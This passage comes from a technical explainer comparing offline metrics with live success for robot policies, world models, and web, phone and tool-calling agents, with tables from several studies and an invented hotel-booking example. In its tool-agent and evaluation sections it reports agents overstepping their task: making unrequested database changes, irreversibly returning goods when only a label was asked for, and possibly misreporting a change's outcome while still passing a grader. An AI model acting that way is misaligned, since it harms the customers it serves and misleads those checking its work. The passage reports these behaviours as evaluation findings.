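Cowling made a similar comparison on a real robot arm built from a few hundred dollars' worth of parts. The arm had 30 seconds to pick up a green ball, ignoring two red ones, and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on 12, 25, 50, 100 or 200 demonstrations and kept another 25 for validation. ACT and Diffusion Policy learned the task from scratch, apart from their pretrained image encoders, while SmolVLA and π0.5 had already been trained on large collections of other robot data. Cowling also trained Diffusion Policy on "trimmed" demonstrations, which leave out the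 pause before the demonstrator first moves.

The policies have different training losses, so Cowling compared them by *action error*. This is the average distance between the joint positions a policy predicts and those the demonstrator commanded, over the steps the robot would carry out before the policy predicts again. Cowling calculated it for 82 checkpoints and compared it with the results of 930 trials on the arm.

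More demonstrations lowered the action error and raised the success rate of every policy. ACT, for example, succeeded in 1 of 40 trials with 12 demonstrations and 37 of 40 with 100. Error and success would therefore be correlated even if the error contained no information beyond the number of demonstrations. To see how strong that correlation would be, Cowling simulated the trials, giving every checkpoint the average success rate for its number of demonstrations. In the table, a negative rank correlation means lower error goes with more success.

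| Policy | Checkpoints | Observed correlation | Expected from number of demonstrations alone | Among checkpoints with the same demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 20 | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| SmolVLA | 20 | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| π0.5 | 15 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | 10 | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, untrimmed | 10 | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

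The observed correlations are all close to the expected ones, so the action error predicted success about as well as a count of the demonstrations did. None of the correlations in the last column differs clearly from zero, but that column is a weak test because most checkpoints had only ten trials. A companion study, *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026), found that two tests of the same checkpoint differed by an average of two successes in ten. Noise of this size could hide a modest relationship.

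Error on the training demonstrations was misleading. A model can fit 12 demonstrations almost perfectly, so the models trained on the least data had the lowest training loss, but they also had the fewest successes. For ACT, the correlation between training loss and success was +0.86, so a developer who selected for low training loss would choose the smallest dataset.

### The lowest error and 3 successes in 110 trials

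Action error also ranked the policies in nearly the reverse order of their success. With 200 demonstrations, the correlation between error and success across the five rows of the table was +0.90. Untrimmed Diffusion Policy had the lowest error in the study but succeeded in only 3 of its 110 trials.

Five policies is a small sample, and a random order would give a correlation at least this high about 4% of the time. The comparison is also unfair, because predictions get less accurate further into the future. Cowling averaged the error over 100 steps (3.3 seconds of movement) for ACT but only 24 steps (0.8 seconds) for Diffusion Policy.

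SmolVLA and π0.5 allow a fairer comparison because both errors are measured over 50 predicted steps. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of trials and π0.5 in 73%.

### Arms that never start moving

Most of the difference came from trials in which SmolVLA's arm never left its resting position. Cowling calls this *initiation failure*. It ended 47% of SmolVLA trials and 96% of untrimmed Diffusion Policy trials, but no ACT or π0.5 trials.

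Held-out demonstrations cannot contain this failure, because the demonstrator always moved eventually. A tendency to stay still can even lower a policy's error on them, because the demonstrator typically paused for 2.8 seconds at the start, or 84 images at 30 a second. Diffusion Policy's error covers the next 24 actions, so for about the first 60 images, the correct prediction is to do nothing. In a real trial, a policy that keeps the arm still receives almost the same image again and is likely to keep it still again, much as a self-driving planner with the inertia problem stays stopped at a green light.

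Removing the pauses from the training data largely fixed the problem. In matched comparisons, Diffusion Policy succeeded in 2 of 40 trials before the pauses were removed and 34 of 70 after. Its validation scores became slightly worse, although the scores are not strictly comparable because trimming also changed the validation images.

The pauses were not the only cause, since ACT and π0.5 learned from the same untrimmed demonstrations and always started. Cowling also ran the main trials in a dimmer room than the one in the recordings. In brighter light, the same untrimmed Diffusion Policy checkpoints started in 16 of 50 trials, compared with 2 of 50 in dim light. Testing on held-out demonstrations recorded in the original lighting could not detect this sensitivity.

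Training runs that differed only in their random seed could also behave very differently. Four SmolVLA models trained on the same 200 demonstrations started in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten trials, although action error differed by only about 1% between SmolVLA seeds.

### Once the arm is moving

SmolVLA's action error correlated only weakly with how often the arm started moving (−0.18), but strongly with how often it succeeded once it moved (−0.81). With 200 demonstrations, the arm started in 21 of 40 trials and succeeded in 15 of those (71%), close to π0.5's 73%, as their similar errors would suggest. Once moving, the arm has to approach the ball, grasp it and carry it to the basket, and the held-out demonstrations contain all these stages. But the correlation of −0.81 covers all five dataset sizes, so the number of demonstrations may explain much of it.

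The study covers only one researcher, one task and one robot arm. It tested only the final checkpoint of each run on the robot, so it cannot confirm robomimic's finding that choosing a checkpoint within a run by validation loss gives a bad one. It does show that a common failure can be entirely absent from the validation data, in which case measuring the error more precisely would not help.

### Why the loss can rise while the actions improve

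Diffusion Policy adds random noise to a demonstrated sequence of actions and trains a network to estimate that noise. SmolVLA and π0.5 use a related method called *flow matching*, in which the network estimates the direction back to the clean actions. In both methods, the loss is the average error of these estimates over many amounts of noise. To produce actions after training, the network starts from pure noise and removes it over several steps, and the robot carries out only the final result.

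Cowling tracked validation loss and action error through training for Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA. At every dataset size, validation loss was lowest at the first saved checkpoint, a tenth of the way through training, and by the end it had risen to between 2.0 and 5.3 times that value. Over the same period, action error stayed roughly level when there were few demonstrations and fell by up to 29% when there were many.

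A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the right action in a held-out situation is 2.1, and the closest action in the training data is 2.0. The test adds noise of 0.05, so the network receives 2.15. A network that has memorised its training actions maps this to 2.0 and estimates the noise at 0.15, which is wrong by 0.10. A network that always estimated zero noise would be wrong by only 0.05 and so have a lower loss. But when generating an action from pure noise, the memorising network ends at 2.0, only 0.1 from the right action, whereas the other network would remove no noise and output a random action.

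Stopping training when validation loss was lowest would have left the action error up to 41% higher than at the end of the run. ACT does not have this problem, because its loss measures action error directly. Cowling did not run the intermediate checkpoints on the arm, but cites a 2024 experiment by M. Barannikov in which Diffusion Policy's success in simulation improved as its validation loss rose. In the same experiment, ACT's success rose by more than 15% while its loss hardly changed, so a flat validation curve does not prove that a policy has stopped improving. The noise explanation also does not cover robomimic's results, because the network tested was not a diffusion or flow-matching model.

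### Models that predict the robot's next state

Some systems learn a *dynamics model*, which predicts how the robot's state will change after each action. A planner can use it to try out actions in advance, and a policy can train inside it as if it were a simulator. Both uses require the model to take its own predictions as input for many steps.

In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) rebuilt one such model, the Robotic World Model, which predicts the movements of a four-legged robot. Singh trained one version with teacher forcing and another on its own rollouts. The data were ten 20-second recordings, and Singh tested on each recording once, using models that had not trained on it.

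When predicting a single step, the teacher-forced version had a relative error 0.009 lower than the rollout-trained version on 300 short extracts. Its error was lower on only six of the ten recordings, so this advantage is uncertain. After 368 steps, or about 7 seconds, the teacher-forced version had 5.9 times the error of the rollout-trained version and was worse on all ten recordings. On two recordings examined more closely, its long forecasts were worse than always predicting the robot's average state, while those of the rollout-trained version were better. A developer who chose between the methods by one-step error would therefore have picked the one that was much less accurate over long forecasts.

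The result comes from one robot walking in one way, with about 0.13% of the data used to train the original model. Singh did not train a policy inside either version, so the experiment does not show how much worse a robot would have moved.

Accurate forecasts along recorded movements may not be enough for planning. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied planners that simulate many possible action sequences and choose the one with the lowest predicted cost. Among models trained in the same way from different random seeds, success rates varied by 14 percentage points and had essentially no correlation with one-step validation error.

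This happens because the planner searches for the plan with the lowest predicted cost. Suppose a model predicts the cost of 999 plans perfectly but wrongly gives the lowest cost to one plan that ends in a crash. Its average error is tiny, yet the planner will choose the crash. You et al. prove that the largest error on any plan the planner considers limits how much worse the chosen plan can be than the best one. If no predicted cost is wrong by more than g, the chosen plan's true cost is at most 2g higher than the best plan's. This is because the model can underestimate the chosen plan's cost by at most g and overestimate the best plan's by at most g, and the planner chooses a plan only if no other plan has a lower predicted cost.

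Average error on recorded data puts no limit on g, because the planner can consider actions that lead to states nobody recorded. You et al. argue that training a model on its own rollouts does not solve this problem, since those rollouts still follow the recorded actions. They recommend collecting data on the missing states or penalizing plans that lead far from the recorded states.

### Measuring error only at critical moments

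When a robot moves a bottle across a table, it spends most of the steps carrying the bottle, and a slightly higher or lower path makes no difference. The grasp takes only a few steps, but a small mistake there can ruin the task. The average error over all steps therefore comes mainly from errors that don't matter.

In *Critical Interval MSE*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured error only during the critical parts of each demonstration, such as grasping, inserting or lining up an object. They used an AI model to find these parts in the videos. They also smoothed the predictions the same way the robot does in use, and allowed for small differences in timing.

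They tested this measure on 27 checkpoints in a simulator with 49 tasks. Its rank correlation with success was −0.87, compared with −0.61 for ordinary squared error. The checkpoint with the lowest error on the new measure had the highest success rate, while the one with the lowest ordinary error had a success rate 42.5 percentage points lower. The table shows the correlations when the researchers varied one feature of the models at a time.

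| What varied | Checkpoints | Ordinary error | Error at critical moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of model | 3 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| Amount of training data | 5 | +0.90 | −0.70 |
| Length of training | 5 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Which weights fine-tuning could change | 6 | −0.77 | −0.94 |
| Size of the part that outputs actions | 5 | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| Pretrained vision-language model | 4 | −0.40 | −1.00 |

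Cowling found that ordinary error fell with more training data, but here it rose. The more successful models generally had higher errors.

Most of the improvement came from restricting the measurement to critical moments, which alone moved the overall correlation from −0.61 to −0.78. The full result may be a little optimistic because the smoothing and timing settings used were the ones that worked best on these same checkpoints, though moderate changes to them made little difference.

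Huang and colleagues compared four policies at a time on a real robot arm, testing each of four tasks once with new objects and once in new surroundings. The new measure ranked all four policies correctly in four of the eight comparisons, while ordinary error did so in one. It did worst when the robot had to pull out a plug in new surroundings, where the correlation was +0.40. Different people had recorded the training and validation demonstrations for that task, so a policy could lose points for not copying the style of the person who recorded the validation demonstrations.

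The measure also penalises valid methods that no demonstration contains, and the researchers consider it less suitable for long tasks that require planning or memory. It would be no better at detecting an arm that never starts, because the opening pause lies outside the critical moments. Cowling proposes testing for that failure separately, by showing a policy the first images of each demonstration and checking whether its predicted actions would move the arm within a second. Nobody has yet compared the results of such a test with real trials.

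### Simulated and automated trials

Closed-loop trials in a simulator can reveal failures that no demonstration contains. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) introduced SIMPLER, which runs policies trained on real data in simulated copies of real scenes. Huang and colleagues say its results correlate strongly with real performance, but note that building new scenes takes time and expertise.

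The simulator's developers judge it partly by how badly it misranks policies. For each policy, they find the largest difference in real success rate between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it. They average these differences to get the *mean maximum rank violation*. Suppose three policies succeed in 70%, 68% and 30% of real trials. If the simulator swaps the first two, the differences are 2, 2 and 0 percentage points, which average 1.3. If it swaps the last two, they are 38, 38 and 0, which average 25.3. The rank correlation is 0.5 in both cases, although only the second mistake would matter much to someone choosing a policy.

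The ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, has a different weakness. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that it can be unstable when the policies have similar real-world success rates, as is likely when a developer compares several good policies.

Simulated images and physics also differ from real ones. In Cowling's trials, a change in lighting alone greatly affected whether one policy started at all, which suggests that such differences could matter a lot. *AutoEval* (2025) compares SIMPLER with a system that runs trials on a real arm automatically. The automated trials matched trials run by people closely, and more closely than either SIMPLER or validation error did. The comparison used one type of arm and a small set of scenes, and the researchers were testing their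 own system against alternatives.

Automated trials still take up a robot's time, and the software has to reset the scene and determine whether each attempt succeeded. Mistakes in either task would distort the results, though people make them too. When Cowling checked the outcomes of 1,340 trials against the camera recordings, 27 were wrong.

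## Web, phone and tool-using agents: matching recorded actions against finishing tasks

Language models can also operate websites, phone apps and company databases for a user. At each step, such an agent reads the user's request, the current screen and a list of earlier actions, then outputs its next action, such as a click or some text to type. Developers test agents either offline, against recordings of people doing tasks, or live, on working software. Recordings are easy to reuse, but software often offers several ways to do the same thing, so an agent can depart from the recording without making a mistake. Offline scores can therefore be too low as well as too high.

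### One recording for each task

Mind2Web, a widely used offline benchmark, contains more than 2,000 tasks that people carried out on 137 websites. At each step, the agent receives a saved copy of the page the person saw and the person's earlier actions. Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024) explain the scoring rules in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*. A step is correct only if the agent picks the same page element as the person, such as a particular button, and the same operation, including any text to type. *Step success* is the share of correct steps, averaged over tasks. *Offline task success* is the share of tasks in which every step is correct. Step success is therefore a teacher-forced score, and offline task success is a form of exact match.

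AndroidControl applies the same approach to phones. *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that roughly 20% of its recorded action types and tap positions were wrong. AndroidControl's test set has 1,000 tasks and 5,477 steps (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *UItron*). If the wrong labels were spread independently over the steps, only about 29% of tasks would have a fully correct recording, which would limit even a perfect agent to about that rate of offline task success. Yang and colleagues corrected the labels to make AndroidControl-v2 and used 398 of its steps in their own tests.

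Live benchmarks measure whether the agent reaches the goal within a step limit. Yang and colleagues allowed 20 steps on AndroidWorld, which uses phone apps; 15 on WebArena-Lite-v2, which uses locally hosted websites; and 30 on Online-Mind2Web, which uses real websites.

### Booking a table

Suppose the task is to book a table for two at a restaurant called Luna on Friday at 7 p.m. The table shows an invented recording and the actions that two agents choose offline. Bold type marks actions that don't match the recording.

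| Step | Recorded action | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for "Luna" | Search for "Luna" | **Click "Italian restaurants"** |
| 2 | Click Luna | Click Luna | Click Luna |
| 3 | Select 2 people | Select 2 people | **Select Friday** |
| 4 | Select Friday | **Select Saturday** | Select Friday |
| 5 | Select 7 p.m. | Select 7 p.m. | Select 7 p.m. |
| 6 | Click "Reserve" | Click "Reserve" | Click "Reserve" |

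Agent A has a step success rate of 83% and Agent B 67%, and both have an offline task success rate of zero. On the live site, Agent A books a table for the wrong day. Agent B finds Luna in the list of Italian restaurants, selects the day and then the number of people, and books the right table.

The offline test also gives an agent no chance to correct a mistake. Agent A might have noticed the wrong day on the next page and gone back, but the test can't detect this because the next saved page shows Friday already selected.

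### More success on live websites

Zheng and colleagues tested four agents on 90 Mind2Web tasks, first offline and then on the live websites. They updated the old dates in tasks and replaced any tasks that had stopped working because a site had changed. A person watched each live run and decided whether the agent had completed the task.

All four agents used models that are now outdated. One was FLAN-T5-XL, a small model fine-tuned on Mind2Web recordings, and another was GPT-4, which read the page's code. The other two were versions of SeeAct, in which GPT-4V looked at a screenshot and described the next action. In the standard version, the model then chose the matching element from a list, while in the assisted version, a person found the element it described. The table gives percentages, with step success averaged over the benchmark's three test sets. FLAN-T5-XL's step success comes from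 all the test tasks, and every other figure comes from the 90-task sample.

| Agent | Step success | Offline task success | Offline, one wrong step allowed | Live task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XL | 44.5 | 4.4 | 24.4 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4 | 29.7 | 1.1 | 12.2 | 13.3 |
| SeeAct | 37.9 | 3.3 | 12.2 | 37.8 |
| SeeAct, assisted | 63.0 | 13.3 | 27.8 | 51.1 |

SeeAct's offline step success and live task success are almost identical, but only by coincidence, because two large differences cancel out. Offline, the score falls from 37.9% for steps to 3.3% for whole tasks, because every step has to match the recorded action. Task success then rises to 37.8% on live websites, where the agent can take other routes and correct its mistakes. For GPT-4, the rise from offline to live tasks makes up for less than half of the drop from steps to whole tasks.

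FLAN-T5-XL completed four tasks offline and eight live, while GPT-4 completed one offline and 12 live. Their order reverses, but the numbers are too small to establish which agent was better. The comparison between FLAN-T5-XL and SeeAct is much clearer. SeeAct completed three tasks offline, one fewer than FLAN-T5-XL, but 34 live.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference between offline and live success mainly to tasks with several workable plans, only one of which was recorded. Fine-tuning may also have fitted FLAN-T5-XL to the habits of the people who made the recordings, which would help it match their actions even where other actions worked equally well. GPT-4V also showed some ability to recover, in one example detecting that a phone number was in the wrong format and proposing a correction.

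Allowing one wrong step in the offline evaluation did not correct the ranking. FLAN-T5-XL scored 24.4%, twice SeeAct's score and nearly three times its own live success rate. Allowing any single mismatch means that a harmless detour is scored the same as an error that books the wrong day.

### Phone agents with similar step scores

Step success was a better guide to task success in Yang and colleagues' tests on phones. They report AndroidControl-v2 step success and AndroidWorld task success for 13 single-model agents. The rank correlation between the two, calculated from their results, is 0.86. The agents range from weak to fairly strong, which makes them easier to rank.

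Agents with similar step scores can differ greatly in how many tasks they complete when run live. Qwen2.5-VL-7B matched the recorded action on 46.5% of steps and completed 7.8% of AndroidWorld tasks, while Qwen3-VL-4B matched it on 49.3% of steps and completed 27.0% of the tasks.

The 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of GUI-Libra dropped furthest between the step-success ranking and the live ranking. The 3-billion-parameter version fell from fifth place to ninth. Yang and colleagues had trained both partly on AndroidControl recordings, so, like FLAN-T5-XL, they may have learned to match the recorded actions better than they learned to finish tasks. This can't be the whole explanation, because the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions had similar training but took the top two places on step success and tied for first on live success.

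Changing how a single model was trained could also affect the two scores differently. Ordinary fine-tuning gave the 3-billion-parameter model a step success of 45.7% on AndroidControl-v2 and a live success of 5.2%. A second method gave more weight to the part of the output that specifies the action and mixed in examples without written reasoning. With the second method, step success fell slightly to 44.5%, but live success rose to 13.0%, an increase from about six of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks to about 15.

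Written reasoning had a similar effect. A version of GUI-Libra trained and run without it matched slightly more steps than the standard model on a corrected version of Mind2Web (43.4% against 42.7%), but completed only 12.2% of AndroidWorld tasks, compared with 25.2%. In this case, the standard model did score higher on AndroidControl-v2 (55.8% against 48.7%), which uses the same kinds of action as AndroidWorld.

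AndroidControl-v2 also has an easier test in which the agent receives an instruction for each step, such as "click the confirm button", instead of only the overall goal. The 8-billion-parameter GUI-Libra scored 88.9% with these instructions and 64.3% without them. Some of the difference comes from bad decisions about what to do next and some from good decisions that aren't in the recording, but the scores don't show how much comes from each.

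### What else can differ between the two scores

The offline and live scores published for an agent do not always come from the same model. Zeng and colleagues trained UItron, an agent with a special focus on Chinese phone apps. They measured step success and task completion against recordings, and built a live test on real Android phones. But they report live results for a version with additional reinforcement learning and offline results for the version without it, so any difference between the scores includes the effect of the extra training.

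The software around a model can also make a large difference to how often it completes tasks. When Yang and colleagues added a module that summarised each step, Qwen3-VL-8B's success rate on AndroidWorld rose from 30.4% to 39.1%. An offline score for the model alone is a poor guide to how the larger system will perform.

Live scores also depend on how task completion is judged. Zeng and colleagues had several vision-language models score each run and averaged the results. Yang and colleagues used two AI judges for Online-Mind2Web. One gave the 8-billion-parameter GUI-Libra a success rate of 19.3%, while the other gave it 36.7%. The first judge also scored an agent based on GPT-5 above one based on GPT-4.1 (26.0% to 22.7%), while the second scored it below (33.3% to 36.7%). A disagreement between offline and live rankings may therefore come partly from errors in the live test.

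### When matching the recording guarantees success

Yang and colleagues prove a lower bound on live success that makes explicit what a step score leaves out:

J ≥ 1 − H × C × (1 − M − η).

J is the probability that the agent completes a task live, and H is the maximum number of steps. M and η (eta) are both averaged over the recorded situations. M, the offline step score, is the probability that the agent picks the recorded action, and η is the probability that it picks a different valid action. So the agent's rate of invalid actions in those situations is 1 − M − η.

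C measures how far the situations the agent reaches differ from those in the recordings. For each situation and each step of a live run, we divide the agent's chance of being in that situation at that step by the situation's share of all recorded steps. C is the largest of these ratios.

The proof assumes that every failed run contains at least one invalid action. At each step, the chance of an invalid action is at most C times the rate in the recorded situations. Adding this up over H steps gives the bound, just as adding up error rates gave eT in imitation learning theory.

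Suppose a task takes ten steps, and at each step an agent picks the recorded action 85% of the time, another valid action 14% of the time and an invalid action 1% of the time. If C were 1, the agent would complete at least 90% of tasks (1 − 10 × 0.01). An evaluator who has only the 85% step score and treats every mismatch as an error would get a lower bound of −50% (1 − 10 × 0.15), which guarantees nothing. The two bounds differ only because the recordings omit some valid actions.

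C is usually much larger than 1, even for an agent that copies the recordings exactly. If every task takes ten steps and visits the phone's home screen only at the start, that screen accounts for all of the agent's first steps but only a tenth of the recorded steps. C is then at least 10, and the guarantee for the same agent falls from 90% to zero. The guarantee is this loose because the theorem defines C by comparing one step of the live run with all the recorded steps together. Comparing each live step with the same step in the recordings would avoid the problem.

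The theorem also requires every situation the agent can reach to appear somewhere in the recordings. Yang and colleagues count the agent's history as part of its situation, so one unrecorded action, even a valid one, gives the agent a history that no recording contains, and the theorem no longer applies. The condition is easier to meet if a situation means only the current screen, since Agent B reaches the same Luna booking page by a different route. But the recordings could still lack a pop-up or an error page.

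For present agents, the bound is more useful as an explanation than as a guarantee. With AndroidWorld's limit of 20 steps, it guarantees nothing unless fewer than 5% of an agent's actions are invalid, even if C is 1. The 8-billion-parameter GUI-Libra chose a different action from the recorded one on 35.7% of AndroidControl-v2 steps, and nobody has counted how many of those actions were valid. The theorem gives only a minimum for live success, so a low step score doesn't imply that live success is low.

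### Keeping the agent close to the recordings

The theorem suggests that a step score should predict live success better if training keeps the agent close to recorded behaviour. GUI-Libra first learns to imitate the recordings, then goes through reinforcement learning that mostly rewards matching recorded actions. Yang and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the first-stage model. They prove that, under further assumptions, this penalty limits both C and η.

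To test the idea, they compared step success on AndroidControl with live success on AndroidWorld at different points in training. The correlation was 0.89 for models trained with the penalty and 0.63 for those trained without it. The reported significance levels imply only about 14 checkpoints in each group, so the difference could be due to chance. Each group also combines models of two sizes, and both correlations would be higher if the larger models did better on both benchmarks.

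The penalty had a clearer effect on performance. Without it, the training reward kept rising as the agents got better at matching the recorded actions in their training data, but their success declined on both new steps and live tasks.

The same ambiguity about valid actions affects training. During reinforcement learning, the model proposes eight actions for each recorded step, and any action that differs from the recorded one is normally penalized. Yang and colleagues reduced this penalty when few of the eight matched, since some of the others may well be valid in that case, whereas a single mismatch among eight is probably wrong. For the 4-billion-parameter model, this change raised AndroidWorld success from 39.1% to 42.6% and WebArena-Lite-v2 success from 22.2% to 24.4%. These are small gains from one model, and the method was sensitive to its settings.

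### Accepting more than one action

*OpenCUA* (2025), a project to train open agents for desktop computers, offers a more optimistic view of offline testing. It reports that offline step success and live success follow a power law when agents have up to 15 steps, meaning that live success is proportional to step success raised to a fixed exponent. The formula p^H is one example, where p is step accuracy and H is the number of steps. Under this formula, raising step accuracy from 50% to 60% on five-step tasks would multiply task success by 1.2^5, or about 2.5.

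This finding is compatible with the weak guarantee in the GUI-Libra theorem, because the theorem's bound has to cover the worst possible agent, while the fitted curve describes only the agents tested. The curve can help a developer estimate how well a similar agent will do live, but it may not hold for an agent trained differently. It may also change with the step limit, since an agent with more steps has more chances to recover from a mistake.

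The project's offline benchmark accepts several actions at a step instead of only one. In the theorem's terms, this moves valid actions from η, which the evaluator can't measure, to M, which it can. In the restaurant example, a benchmark that accepted the "Italian restaurants" link, and the day and the number of people in either order, would raise Agent B's step score from 67% to 100%. Agent A's score would stay at 83%, so the better agent would rank first.

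Somebody has to find and check these alternatives, and any they miss still count as errors. Accepting more actions also leaves C unchanged. After Agent B clicks the "Italian restaurants" link, the next saved page still shows the results of searching for Luna, so the test does not measure whether the agent could find Luna in the longer list.

An approach that takes less work is to let the agent answer four times and count the step as correct if any answer matches. This gives the agent credit when the recorded action is one of several it considers, but it also rewards guessing. On AndroidControl-v2, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 72.9% under this rule and the 8-billion-parameter GUI-Libra scored 70.6%. On AndroidWorld, where a phone carries out one action at a time, GUI-Libra completed 42.6% of tasks and the Qwen model 32.2%. The ordinary single-answer score had also ranked GUI-Libra higher.

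### Tool calls with and without the reference history

Some agents call software tools, such as ones that look up an order or arrange a return, instead of clicking on a screen. *TRACER* (Kher, DK and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents both with teacher forcing and in free-running tests, where the model's input contained its own earlier calls and reasoning.

The program TRACER shortens the list of tools a model has to choose from. It stores the sequences of tool calls from past successful conversations and finds the point that matches the agent's calls so far. It then ranks the tools that came next by how common they were and how closely the earlier conversations resemble the current one. The main test environment combines simulated customer service for a shop and a telecoms company and has 128 tools.

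The paper's scores for the two regimes are not directly comparable because each uses a different measure. With teacher forcing, Kher and colleagues report the share of steps at which the model chose the right tool. In free-running tests, they report the share of customer requests that the agent completed. A grader checks the final state of the database and, for requests that only need information, whether the agent looked up what it should have.

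However, we can compare how much the shortlist helped under each measure. The table shows the change in percentage points relative to giving the model all 128 tools. Each row uses the shortlist length that worked best for that model in free-running tests.

| Model | Tools shown | Change in right tool choices, teacher-forced | Change in completed requests, free-running |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | +1.5 | +0.1 |
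| GPT-5.4-mini | 20 | +0.3 | +15.2 |

The smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, completed at least 13.7 percentage points more requests with shortlists of every length tested than with the full list of tools, but the teacher-forced test showed almost none of this improvement. For GPT-5.4, the teacher-forced test made short lists look better than they were. A list of only five tools raised its teacher-forced accuracy from 57.2% to 61.9%, but in free-running tests it needed 30 tools to match its success with the full list.

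The step score also understated how many requests GPT-5.4 could complete. With 30 tools shown, it chose the right tool on 59.0% of teacher-forced steps. Requests took about 2.6 calls on average, so if errors were independent and any error made the request fail, it would complete about 26% of requests. It completed 58.3%. This may be partly because errors cluster in the harder requests. Kher and colleagues also point out that agents can often call tools in a different order and still succeed. The teacher-forced test accepts alternatives at only a few steps.

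Wrong tool choices can also differ greatly in how much harm they do, but the step score counts each as one error. On 315 steps that required one of five specialised tools, GPT-5.4 with the full list chose a general tool for looking up order details 36.4% of the time. TRACER reduced this to 16.4%. An unnecessary look-up changes nothing in the database, and a free-running agent can still call the right tool afterwards. This may be one reason why GPT-5.4's better step scores did not lead to more completed requests. In another case, a customer asked only for a return label and the model tried to return the goods, which it could not undo.

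The free-running tests also helped the agent. The grader ended a run as soon as the agent had completed the request, or after 20 steps, so the agent never had to decide when to stop. An agent could therefore pass even if it would have made an unwanted change after finishing the task.

Kher and colleagues also measured how often agents reached sequences of calls that were not in the stored conversations. For GPT-5.4 with 128 tools, this happened on 12.7% of steps with teacher forcing and 36.7% when the model ran on its own output. At these steps, TRACER can only compare the conversation with each tool's description. In the teacher-forced tests with ten tools shown, accuracy on unfamiliar sequences was 42.6 points below overall accuracy.

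The increase directly measures distribution shift, but a valid call in an unusual order can lead to an unfamiliar sequence, just as a mistake can. The researchers did not measure accuracy at these steps in the free-running tests, where self-conditioning could lower it further. They propose giving the model the full list of tools whenever it reaches an unfamiliar sequence. From the teacher-forced tests, they estimate that this would raise accuracy at those steps by an average of 38 points and keep 84% of the saving in input length, but they have not yet tried it on agents running on their own output.

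## How to measure reliability before deployment

Teacher-forced tests are quick and free-running tests are slow, so it makes sense to run the teacher-forced tests first and use their results to decide what to look for in the free-running ones. Suppose a hotel chain wants an agent that changes guests' bookings. Its developer has 200 held-out tasks, each with a recorded solution of ten actions, and a trained clerk needs about 12 minutes for each task. The only difficult decision is step four, where the agent has to choose a new room rate that the hotel's rules allow. In the first tests, the guest states the whole request at the start, the booking system always responds to the same actions in the same way, and the agent uses greedy decoding. All the figures for this agent are invented.

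### Check that scoring and generation agree

Developers often score steps with one program and generate plans with another. In a setting as predictable as this one, if the agent gets every step of a plan right under teacher forcing, its rollout should reproduce that plan exactly. The agent does get every step right in 140 of the 200 plans. Suppose, however, that its first rollouts reproduce only 90 of those 140. That mismatch would mean that the two programs either give the model different inputs or do the arithmetic differently.

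To find out whether rounding or different inputs caused the mismatch, the developer compares the probabilities that the two programs give at the first token that differs. If the two leading tokens are almost tied in both programs, rounding may have caused the difference. If one program gives a token a probability of 98% and the other gives it 20%, the inputs probably differ. Here the generation program had left the hotel's rules out of the prompt. After the developer fixes this, the rollouts reproduce 139 of the 140 plans, and the remaining one involves a near tie.

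Accuracy in greedy output can also collapse when the software is working properly. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) examines a way of storing a passage of text in a single list of numbers, which is adjusted until a language model can reproduce the passage from it. With three Llama models, accuracy on the stored passages was about 99% under teacher forcing but below 1% in greedy output. The errors were concentrated in the first two tokens, and the second was wrong in every passage. When the researchers instead lengthened the passage one token at a time, continuing only once every token was right, greedy output was perfect too. A developer who sees such a collapse should look for an early error in the teacher-forced results before blaming numerical differences.

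### Break the step score down

The hotel agent gets 80 of the 2,000 teacher-forced steps wrong, and most of the errors are at step four.

| Steps scored | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All ten positions (2,000 steps) | 80 | 96.0% |
| Step four (200 steps) | 50 | 75.0% |
| The other nine positions (1,800 steps) | 30 | 98.3% |

The agent gets every step right in 70% of plans. The developer should publish this figure and the 75% accuracy for step four alongside the 96% average, because the average alone doesn't show that the agent gets step four wrong a quarter of the time.

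In many tasks the difficult decision varies in position, so someone has to mark the steps where several actions are possible but only some lead to the goal. They should do this before seeing the model's errors, or they may label a step as a decision because the model got it wrong. The held-out tasks also have to differ from the training tasks in more than names and dates, or a high score may only show that the model remembers the pattern.

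### Judge free runs by what they change

The agent next attempts the same 200 tasks, continuing from its own output at each step, and a program compares the final booking records with the correct ones. The agent completes 150 tasks, or 75%. It reproduces the recorded solution in 139 of them and takes another route in the other 11.

Two benchmarks for customer service agents use this kind of check. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) wrote each customer's instructions so that only one final database state would be correct, however the conversation went. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) used a similar comparison for 507 tasks in shops, hotels, car insurance and company support desks. Their program checks for missing changes, wrong values and changes to records the agent should have left alone.

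Li and colleagues also found that, among 79,853 failed runs by 12 models, 81% ended cleanly after at least one action that changed data, and 67% also had no error message in the last tool response. A weaker test that looked only for these signs would have passed those runs. In 43% of the failures, the agent had made a change that the task did not call for.

An agent can behave badly and still leave the database correct. Yao and colleagues note that an agent could return a customer's goods without first getting the customer's agreement and still pass their test. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, the scoring of 477 of the 507 tasks doesn't depend on the agent's final message, so on those tasks an agent could change the right booking, tell the guest that the change had failed, and get full marks. The hotel's developer therefore also searches the logs for broken rules and checks what the agent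 told the guest. Suppose the developer finds nothing wrong with the 150 completed tasks.

### Find out why tasks fail

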